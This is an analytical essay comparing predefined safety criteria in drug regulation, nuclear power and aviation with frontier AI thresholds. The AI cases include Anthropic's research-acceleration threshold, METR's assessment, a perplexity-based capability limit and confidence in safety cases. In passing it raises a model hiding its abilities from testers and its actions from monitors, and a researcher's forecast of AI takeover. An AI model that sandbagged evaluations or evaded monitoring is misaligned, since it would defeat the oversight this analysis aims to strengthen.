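The last item is the same problem as choosing the best of five metrics for an AI model. The FDA aims to reply to a request within 45 days. It won't consider a clinical trial that has already begun to screen or enrol patients, and if the company makes changes the agency didn't ask for during the review, the agency normally treats the request as withdrawn.

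An agreement covers only the critical parts of the trial's design, and the FDA still reviews the whole application. A trial can therefore follow the agreed protocol and succeed without leading to approval. The procedure is also voluntary, so a company that fails to get an agreement can run the trial anyway and argue for its design later.

Once the trial has started, the FDA can change the agreement only if the company consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division finds that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since testing began. Such issues include data suggesting that the endpoint doesn't matter to patients, a safety problem in related drugs, and false information from the company. The director has to explain the issue in writing and offer a meeting, and the company can appeal. If the company departs from the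 protocol in an important way, the agreement no longer binds the FDA.

By its own count, the FDA rescinded fewer than 1% of the more than 1,000 trial agreements that its drug centre made between 1997 and 2016. This low rate probably makes the agreements look more dependable than they are. The FDA has little reason to rescind an agreement when the drug fails its agreed trial, so the rate among drugs that passed must be higher.

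### An agreement built on the wrong measure

One of the rescinded agreements concerned Amarin's drug Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid from fish oil. In 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it for people on statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) whose triglycerides were still moderately high. Doctors treat these patients to prevent heart attacks and strokes, but testing whether a drug does so takes years. In July 2009 the FDA and Amarin had therefore agreed on a trial called ANCHOR, which would measure the change in triglycerides over 12 weeks. Medical researchers call such a substitute measure a surrogate endpoint, and it serves the same purpose as a proxy test in an AI safety case.

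According to the judge's opinion in a later lawsuit, *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States FDA* (Engelmayer, 2015), the agreement required Amarin, as a precaution, to enrol at least half the patients for a second trial before the FDA would review the ANCHOR results. This trial, REDUCE-IT, would count heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events. Amarin claimed that the enrolment requirement cost it more than $100 million and delayed its application by over 16 months.

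ANCHOR met every numerical target. Patients on Vascepa did 21.5% better on triglycerides than patients on placebo, and Amarin applied for approval on 21 February 2013. But evidence against the surrogate had been building up since shortly after the agreement. Rosebraugh (2015), in *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh*, a sworn statement by the FDA official whose office handled the application, describes three large trials in patients on statins:

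| Trial | Drug added to a statin | Results made public |
|---|---|---|
| ACCORD-Lipid | Fenofibrate | March 2010 |
| AIM-HIGH | Niacin | December 2011 |
| HPS2-THRIVE | Niacin, with a drug to reduce flushing | March 2013 |

All three treatments lowered triglycerides, but none significantly reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In October 2013 a panel of outside experts voted 9 to 2 against approving Vascepa for the new use before REDUCE-IT was complete. The FDA rescinded the agreement two weeks later. Amarin lost appeals at three levels of the agency, and the FDA refused the application in April 2015.

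Amarin objected that fenofibrate and niacin belong to different drug classes and work differently in the body. This was a reasonable defence of Vascepa, but it didn't support using triglycerides as a surrogate. If the benefit of lowering triglycerides depends on the drug, a fall in triglycerides can't show by itself that a new drug works. The FDA was also consistent, because it removed the corresponding uses from the labels of a niacin product and a fenofibrate product.

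The timing was bad for Amarin because all three trials reported after the agreement, the first of them eight months later. Two months after that, the FDA and Amarin amended the agreement and carried on. HPS2-THRIVE, which the agency expected to be more definitive than AIM-HIGH because it had over seven times as many patients, reported 16 days after Amarin applied. The two sides may also have understood the agreement differently. Engelmayer wrote that the FDA must approve a drug that meets the agreed benchmarks, but the agency stated in its 2018 guidance that an agreement does not guarantee approval.

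REDUCE-IT, which followed 8,179 patients for a median of 4.9 years, later showed that Vascepa reduced cardiovascular events. *The Road to Approval* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that 17.2% of patients on the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or another of the listed events, compared with 22.0% of those on placebo. In December 2019, six years after it rescinded the agreement, the FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk.

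The benefit was larger than the fall in triglycerides could explain, and was similar whatever a patient's starting level. The drug apparently works mostly in other ways, perhaps by reducing inflammation or stabilising the deposits in arteries. ANCHOR therefore supported the right conclusion about Vascepa for a largely wrong reason.

Some cardiologists doubt that the benefit was so large. The placebo was mineral oil, and cholesterol and a marker of inflammation both rose in the patients who took it. In *REDUCE-IT*, a TCTMD news report on the trial, Steven Nissen said that the placebo might have been harmful and made the drug look better. Another cardiologist replied that the rise in cholesterol was too small to account for a 25% reduction in risk. *Do patients benefit from omega-3 fatty acids?* also says that the changes were very small in absolute terms. STRENGTH, a trial of a different omega-3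 mixture, used corn oil as its placebo and stopped early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Nissen helped to lead STRENGTH and one of Wang's co-authors led REDUCE-IT.

Even if the REDUCE-IT result is entirely right, I think it is hard to fault the decision to rescind.

Niacin and fenofibrate would have met a pass mark based on triglycerides, as Vascepa would have, but in patients already on statins those two drugs added side effects without a demonstrated benefit. Waiting also did harm. By the trial's figures, for every 1,000 such patients who went without Vascepa for about five years, about 48 more had one of the listed events. Doctors could lawfully prescribe the drug for this use in the meantime, so the actual harm was smaller than a complete ban would have caused. The precaution in the original agreement also helped, because the trial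 that could settle the question was already under way when the surrogate failed.

### Large heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined what happens when researchers have to name their main outcome early. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, including two of the trials that undermined ANCHOR. Researchers had registered none of the trials published before 2000 in advance, but had registered all the later ones on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that requires them to declare their primary and secondary outcomes.

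| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The most plausible link between registration and this drop is that researchers could no longer choose their best result as the main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If those researchers could have presented that measure as the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

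This is suggestive, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000, because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after), which counts against the idea that later drugs faced tougher competition. They could not rule out that better routine care had left less room for improvement, or that the institute's closer involvement in later trials made a difference. They decline to call the relationship causal.

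The kind of outcome changed as well. Going by the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 10 of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most later trials counted illness or death, which are harder to improve. This can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate also fell among trials that counted illness or death, from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

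Large trials in other fields often find no benefit too. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials, of which 33 (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. That is well above the heart trials' 8%, so the heart trials may have been an unusually disappointing group. Registration probably caused part of the drop, but nobody can tell how much from these figures.

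### Two levels for each nuclear target

Nuclear regulators can't wait to count meltdowns the way a drug trial counts heart attacks, so Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes numerical targets in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. Most targets have two values, a basic safety level and a basic safety objective. ONR expects any new plant to meet the basic safety level. The basic safety objective is much stricter, and inspectors will not normally press for further improvements once a plant meets it.

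| Target | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose to any person off the site in normal operation | 1 millisievert a year, which is also the legal limit | 0.02 millisieverts a year |
| Chance of accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

The operator must reduce a risk that falls between the limit and the objective as far as is reasonably practicable. This legal duty still applies below the objective, so an operator can't refuse a cheap improvement just because it has met it. Two values work better than a single pass mark when the risk is uncertain, because the operator of a plant just inside the limit must still justify every precaution it leaves out.

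The two targets in the table need different evidence. Instruments can measure a dose, but engineers have to calculate the chance of a major accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, and operating experience can't confirm the answer. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Even if there had been no major accidents in that time, the record would show, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than about once in 6,700 reactor-years, and Chernobyl was a major accident. The limit in the chatbot example is in the same range, and an AI developer would have to calculate its risk without decades of data on how the parts fail.

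Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reviews a reactor design in stages before anyone builds it there. This Generic Design Assessment starts with the fundamentals of the design and the safety case, then moves on to the detailed evidence. Regulators gave Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor interim acceptance in December 2011, with 51 issues to resolve, and didn't give it final acceptance until March 2017. During the review of the EPR reactor, regulators questioned whether its computerised control and safety systems were independent enough, and the designers added a backup safety system that uses no computers. That change would have been far more expensive in a finished plant. After a design is accepted, the operator still needs a site licence and ONR's permission at later stages, such as the start of construction.

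### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators derived their best-known safety criterion from accident records. In older airliners, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and problems with the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one serious accident in 10 million flight hours from all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failures that could each destroy it, and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure to occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

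A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous operation. By the sample-size formula given earlier, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this limit takes three times that long without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the system.

Manufacturers can avoid this problem for hardware by combining parts. If 100 pumps run for about four months without a failure, that is good evidence that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Two such pumps, if they fail independently, will both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Running two copies of a program doesn't give this protection, because both copies contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs.

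In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined alternatives to measuring software's failure rate by testing. One is to have separate teams write their own versions of the software. But someone must then show that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that establishing this by testing is as infeasible as establishing the original failure rate. Programmers working separately had already made some of the same mistakes.

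Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for some time without failing, and we have no other reason to trust it, their analysis gives it only about a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. After 1,000 faultless hours, the chance of a failure in the next ten hours is still about 1%. Someone who concludes from such a test that the failure rate is one in a billion must have been almost sure of it beforehand.

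Aviation authorities therefore rely mainly on a required process instead of asking software developers to demonstrate the number. The industry standard DO-178C sets out this process and assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect of a failure. The top level has 71 objectives. For example, the developer must trace each requirement through to the code and show in tests that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Someone other than the author must check much of the work. The developer gives the certification authority a plan for meeting the objectives and seeks its agreement, so the two sides settle the criteria early. However, those criteria concern how the developer did the work, and the standard attaches no failure rate to any level.

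Nobody has proved that software meeting all 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours. The main reason to trust the process is that airliners built this way have rarely crashed because of software. The process also depends on a correct hazard analysis. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. MCAS was working as specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data on two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

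### The Nimrod safety case

A complete set of documents can also hide poor analysis. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, completing it in stages up to 2005. The safety case included a hazard log, agreed categories of severity and likelihood, and a role for QinetiQ as independent adviser, and the ministry had signed it off.

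Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of a Nimrod aircraft. BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified when it presented the work as complete, and did not tell its customer how many. The Ministry of Defence's project team then closed the outstanding hazards on inadequate grounds, and QinetiQ endorsed the result without checking it properly. The analysis described a fuel leak in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable, although leaks were common across the fleet. Nimrods had flown for over 30 years, and nearly everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

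A rule against signing off a safety case with open hazards would have caught the problem at handover. But it would also have given the team another reason to close hazards on thin evidence, which the team did even without the rule. The people applying the categories needed to believe that the answer might be "unsafe", which no criterion can ensure.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of reassurance. Clymer and colleagues later suggested that AI regulators should review risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical research on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

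### What AI has in common with these industries

Frontier AI developers have some advantages over these industries. They can run the same model through thousands of tests in a day, whereas the REDUCE-IT trial took years. Every copy of a model is identical, and a developer that hosts its model can record how people use it and withdraw it quickly if something goes wrong. An airline grounding its fleet has to wait for aircraft in flight to land. These advantages don't help much once a developer has published a model's weights.

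Registration would also be easy to copy. A developer could file its metric, test procedure and pass mark with an outside body before testing, and the body could keep the file sealed if publishing it would help attackers. Nobody would have to agree on the right test first. Outsiders could then see whether the developer had reported the result it said it would, which they could not do with the private pass marks for GPT-6 Astra.

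The FDA, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the aviation authorities can all withhold approval before the public is exposed to a product. AI mostly lacks a regulator with this power. Neither the EU's AI Office nor Britain's AI Security Institute has it.

Developers also have no equivalent of REDUCE-IT. Nobody can run a trial that counts biological attacks, and a year without one is weak evidence that a quiz on laboratory methods was a good proxy. Proxies are somewhat easier to check in cybersecurity, where real attacks are frequent and often leave records that investigators can compare with test scores. The rarest and worst AI harms are more like failures in aviation software, where the acceptable failure rate is far too low to verify by testing.

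Aviation regulators trusted a process, which they could do because aircraft built that way had flown for decades. No method of training a frontier model has a comparable record. Developers change their methods with each generation of models, and new generations arrive within months, faster than ONR can assess a reactor design. An AI regulator could still require steps such as independent review or tamper-proof records, but it would have to choose most of them on engineering judgement, without evidence that models built that way turn out to be safe.

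## Do predefined criteria narrow disagreement about AI models?

When the FDA refused Vascepa after the ANCHOR trial, nobody disputed the fall in triglycerides, only whether it meant fewer heart attacks. People who argue about releasing an AI model can also be arguing about different things:

- whether the model met the criterion
- whether meeting the criterion shows that the model is safe enough
- whether the limit behind the criterion is the right one

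Prior agreement helps most in settling whether the model met the criterion, because the parties can write the rules for that themselves. If they specify the test, the model version and how to treat borderline scores, they leave little to argue about. But their agreement doesn't make a pass evidence of safety. A quiz, for example, must also track the model's ability to help in a laboratory. Agreement on the limit does count for something, since the limit depends partly on values, but only among those who took part, and not for people who bear the risk but had no say.

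A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on what people believe about the test. An optimist thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a pessimist thinks the chance is 60%. If *d* is that chance, *b* is the chance that a dangerous model passes the test, and *g* is the chance that a safe one passes, then the chance of danger after a pass is

P(danger | pass) = d·b / (d·b + (1 − d)·g)

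Both think that a safe model passes 90% of the time.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 60% |
| After a pass, if both think dangerous models pass 20% of the time | 2% | 25% |
| After a pass, if the pessimist thinks they pass 80% of the time | 2% | 57% |

When the two agree on how often the test misses a dangerous model, a pass narrows the gap between their risk estimates from 50 percentage points to 23. They would still disagree about release if both wanted the risk below 5%, and it would take three such passes, on independent tests, to bring the pessimist's estimate below 5%. When they disagree on how often the test misses a dangerous model, the same pass widens the gap to 55 points, even though both accept the result and agreed on the pass mark beforehand.

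### Anthropic's factor of two

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research as the point at which the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its AI development. This threshold is more precise than most published ones because it specifies a rate of progress and the safeguards planned for that point.

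In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

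In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

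Anthropic's public statement was true of its best estimate, 1.97, which was below the threshold of 2. The two organisations disagreed about how to treat an estimate that is just under the threshold and could easily be wrong. Anthropic could have prevented most of this dispute with a rule for near misses, such as a promise to treat the threshold as crossed if the chance of that was at least one in four. OpenAI followed a stricter rule in August, when it extended its monitoring of Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

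### What METR found inside the company

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they were the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff surveys and records of how much the company uses its own AI.

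Their main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The speed-up depends on how the analyst uses it and what else the analyst considers:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Growth in the AECI since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
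| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| The philosopher Toby Ord's reading, which treats part of the rise as a one-off jump from a larger training run | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2 is very roughly 40%. On this evidence alone, an evaluator who treats the threshold as crossed only if that is more likely than not would say Anthropic hasn't crossed it, while an evaluator who treats it as crossed unless they are confident it hasn't been would say Anthropic has.

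The speed-up also depends on the choice of baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than the scores from those years suggest, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The comparison with other developers has a similar problem. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

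The threshold is also ambiguous about whether it covers all acceleration or only acceleration caused by AI. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would raise progress to 1.8 times the old rate. Total progress would then be right at a twofold threshold, but progress caused by AI would be below it. All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a right answer. METR is less sure how the pace has changed on messier work.

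Setting the threshold at two still left at least five choices: the index, the baseline, the cause, the kinds of task and the treatment of uncertainty. Any of them could change whether the result crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have made all five beforehand without knowing how fast its models would improve.

### Observed progress and expected progress

Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its public offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The company's policy allows this because the threshold applies to both observed and expected speed-ups.

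Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an outside organization, wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic thus nearly agreed that the threshold had been met, but they did not agree on why or when.

The date matters because Anthropic's plans for security and monitoring depend on it. Those measures were due in July if the July models crossed the threshold, but the company has more time if only the next models will cross it. The grounds for the claim also affect who can check it, because an outside evaluator can test a claim about observed progress against past scores, while a claim about future models rests on forecasts that mostly only the developer can make. Counting expected progress is still sensible, since a developer that waits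 for proof may not have its protections ready when it needs them. The policy would be easier to enforce if Anthropic published the forecast and the date it first exceeded two.

The filing also did not specify the consequence; Rodriguez notes that Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. Co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on how the company measures up to its policy, with new safety and security steps, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

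### Did the number bring people together?

Several people changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

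A shared metric partly explains why the disagreement narrowed. Greenblatt could tell he had been wrong because his forecast and METR's measurement were both multiples of the old rate. If he had predicted "moderate" acceleration, he could have kept his view. But access to Anthropic's data probably helped more. A rough comparison is METR's earlier review, published in May, which rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report on the same danger (METR, 2026). METR thought the company's staff survey was too small, too coarse and too poorly framed to show much about risk, and that the argument ignored the possibility of large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

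By November the disagreement was much narrower. METR accepted that the risk was low and objected mainly to how Anthropic had described a figure of 1.97. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research between the two reports, so better wording may have helped. But METR also spent eleven weeks inside the company the second time, and with only one company and one reviewer, nobody can separate the two effects.

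The public got much less out of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The redactions also affect the dispute with Ord. His reading of the benchmark scores is reasonable, but Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Ord can't examine the main reason, and even METR's staff, who could, did not all agree, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes.

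People who accept the figure of two also draw very different conclusions from it. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thinks that AI would then probably take over. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the figure and thinks time is running out. METR considers it a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, but stresses that it may have missed important bottlenecks. They now disagree about what a doubling leads to, and setting a threshold at two does not help resolve that.

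### A biology result that a critic accepted

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns help with existing weapons of these kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated the higher threshold since its previous risk report.

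Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic's policies, agreed with the result in his review of the model, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in ability before it happened. His doubt is compatible with every score Anthropic reported. Suppose five successive models score 20, 24, 28, 32 and 36 on a test with a limit of 60. A reader who expects steady progress will expect several more models to stay below the limit, but one who thinks ability can jump can accept all five scores and still think they don't predict the sixth.

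A developer could partly answer this objection by testing partly trained models at fixed intervals, which would limit how long a jump could go unnoticed. It could also publish a forecast of the next model's score and treat a large error as a reason to stop and investigate. Neither step would satisfy someone who thinks the test measures the wrong skill.

Agreeing on the result is still useful to a company and its critic. They can focus on the quality of the test, and if the next model does jump, both will know which of them was wrong.

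### A dispute over the metric itself

In the Anthropic case, the people involved at least agreed to measure the speed of progress. A proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026 raised the question of what to measure at all. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

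A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The measure is attractive for an agreement between companies because any developer can compute it, it gives a single number, and it can still distinguish between models that all score 100% on a set of exam questions.

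Comparing models by perplexity still requires a detailed procedure. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total loss of 500 (the sum in the formula, without its minus sign), but one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a perplexity of about 7.4 and the second about 12.2. To make the figures comparable, the companies would have to measure the loss per character or byte. They would also need a text that no model had seen in training and a rule about which version of each model to test. Competitors can settle all of this in advance.

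Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Companies first train a model to predict text, which lowers its perplexity, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. The second stage can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by spending more on the second stage.

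Kaplan's objection is hard to answer with a better procedure, because two companies could measure perplexity identically and agree that both their models were under the limit, even though the models differed greatly in ability. Models also passed the human level on this measure years before they could do most human work. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that even small models of the time beat people at this task. If the limits describe how far AI may exceed human ability, the companies would therefore need another way to decide where on the scale the danger begins.

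An index of many benchmarks, such as the one METR used, covers more of what matters but requires the companies to agree on which benchmarks to include and how to weight them. Setting limits on both might be a sensible compromise, since a company that shifted its effort to reinforcement learning would then run into the second limit. However, the companies would have to agree on two limits instead of one.

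Even so, the exchange moved faster than most disputes over AI safety. Within five days, a competitor had scored its own models on OpenAI's proposed metric, published the results, and explained what it thought was wrong with the metric. Both companies could take positions specific enough for others to check because OpenAI had proposed a metric rather than a principle.

### How small doubts add up

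A safety case contains many claims, so small disagreements between reviewers about each claim may add up to a large disagreement about the whole case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how confidence in the parts of a safety case becomes confidence in the whole. They assessed a fragment of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues using Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for judging how strongly to believe each claim.

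The fragment has seven components, and the conclusion holds only if all seven do. Barrett and colleagues combined their probabilities in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven probabilities, which assumes that they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the seven chances of being wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needs a probability of about 99.3% under either method:

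- Product: 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.993

Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be very hard to reach for claims about uncertain future events. The seven components are also only a small part of a full safety case.

The same arithmetic explains how reviewers who nearly agree on every component can reach opposite verdicts. A reviewer who is 99.3% sure of each component is 95% sure of the conclusion. A colleague who is 95% sure of each is only 70% sure of the conclusion by the product method, and 65% sure by the sum of doubts. If they discussed any one component, they would probably think they agreed. If a required level of confidence for the whole were set in advance, they would know what their difference means for release, but they would still differ.

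The result depends on the structure of the argument. Barrett and colleagues note that confidence in a claim may rise if several diverse arguments support it. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound give 96% confidence that at least one of them is. For an AI model, one argument might rest on the model's weak hacking ability and another on monitoring. But the arguments have to fail for different reasons, and a model that hid its abilities from testers might also hide its actions from monitors.

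A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. "The chance of cyberattacks causing more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1% a year" is easier to defend than "The model poses no cyber risk" because it allows for some failures. Reviewers may then agree that the argument is sound but disagree about whether 1% is acceptable, which is arguably where the disagreement belongs.

Some safety engineers criticize attempts to quantify confidence in safety cases. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, reviewed a range of methods and showed that they can give implausible results in some cases. Most proponents had supported their method with an illustrative example where the answer looked reasonable, rather than an experiment. Barrett and colleagues themselves find credible numbers difficult to produce. They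 think the main benefit of seeking numbers is that it leads to better safety cases, partly because it brings out defeaters.

People outside the company should also look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The developer should then rank the defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. This ranking could narrow disagreement, because a developer and a critic who can't agree on the conclusion may still agree on which doubt to investigate next.

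### A panel of language models

To assign probabilities to individual claims in the cyberattack case, Barrett and colleagues used language models to estimate the probability of defeaters. Their procedure is a version of the Delphi method in which language models play all of the experts. It resembles the rounds of separate and revised estimates that Murray and colleagues collected from human experts. Barrett and colleagues argue that their method is easier for others to reproduce than a panel of people, and potentially more transparent, and they recommend further investigation.

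A critic can at least rerun the procedure, change one assumption and see what happens, which no human panel will put up with for long. But if the models agree, that gives little reason to think they are right. Models learn from overlapping text, and several "experts" may be one model with different instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with the correlation *ρ* between the members' errors. For a panel of *n* members, the effective number of independent opinions is

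n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

If the correlation between members' errors is 0.8, a panel of ten is equivalent to about 1.2 independent members, and a panel of a hundred is still equivalent to only about 1.2. The panel's answers may therefore agree closely and all be wrong. Human experts' errors are correlated too, but a regulator can reduce the correlation by choosing people with different training, employers and incentives.

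The other problem is that people disagree partly about how much risk to accept in a release and who should bear it, and a panel of models has no authority to accept a risk for anyone. Its independence is also doubtful if the reviewer is the model under review or another from the same company. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of risks from misaligned models. That review may well catch errors, but a critic who doubts that Claude can be trusted has no reason to be reassured by it.

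### How far human reviewers agree

Researchers seem to have published little on how often two reviewers of the same safety case reach the same verdict. Evidence from intelligence analysis suggests that people can agree on wording and still disagree about what it means. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that produced the estimate, writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he later asked the analysts what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

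Anthropic uses similar language in its August report, where it claims it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment running through all of its behaviour without the company knowing. It supports this with several narrower claims, two of which use only the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely". If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 and another takes it to mean one in 1,000, both could accept the claim while disagreeing about the risk by a factor of 50. Putting numbers next to the words would expose the difference, though it would add some false precision.

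In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees that followed the same instructions. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* reports that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have differed on about 35%, so the shared criteria and expertise helped but left a great deal of disagreement. Safety criteria such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently minimize" are about as vague as those in peer review. However, judging whether a model is dangerous differs from judging a paper's originality, and safety reviewers may have more evidence and time.

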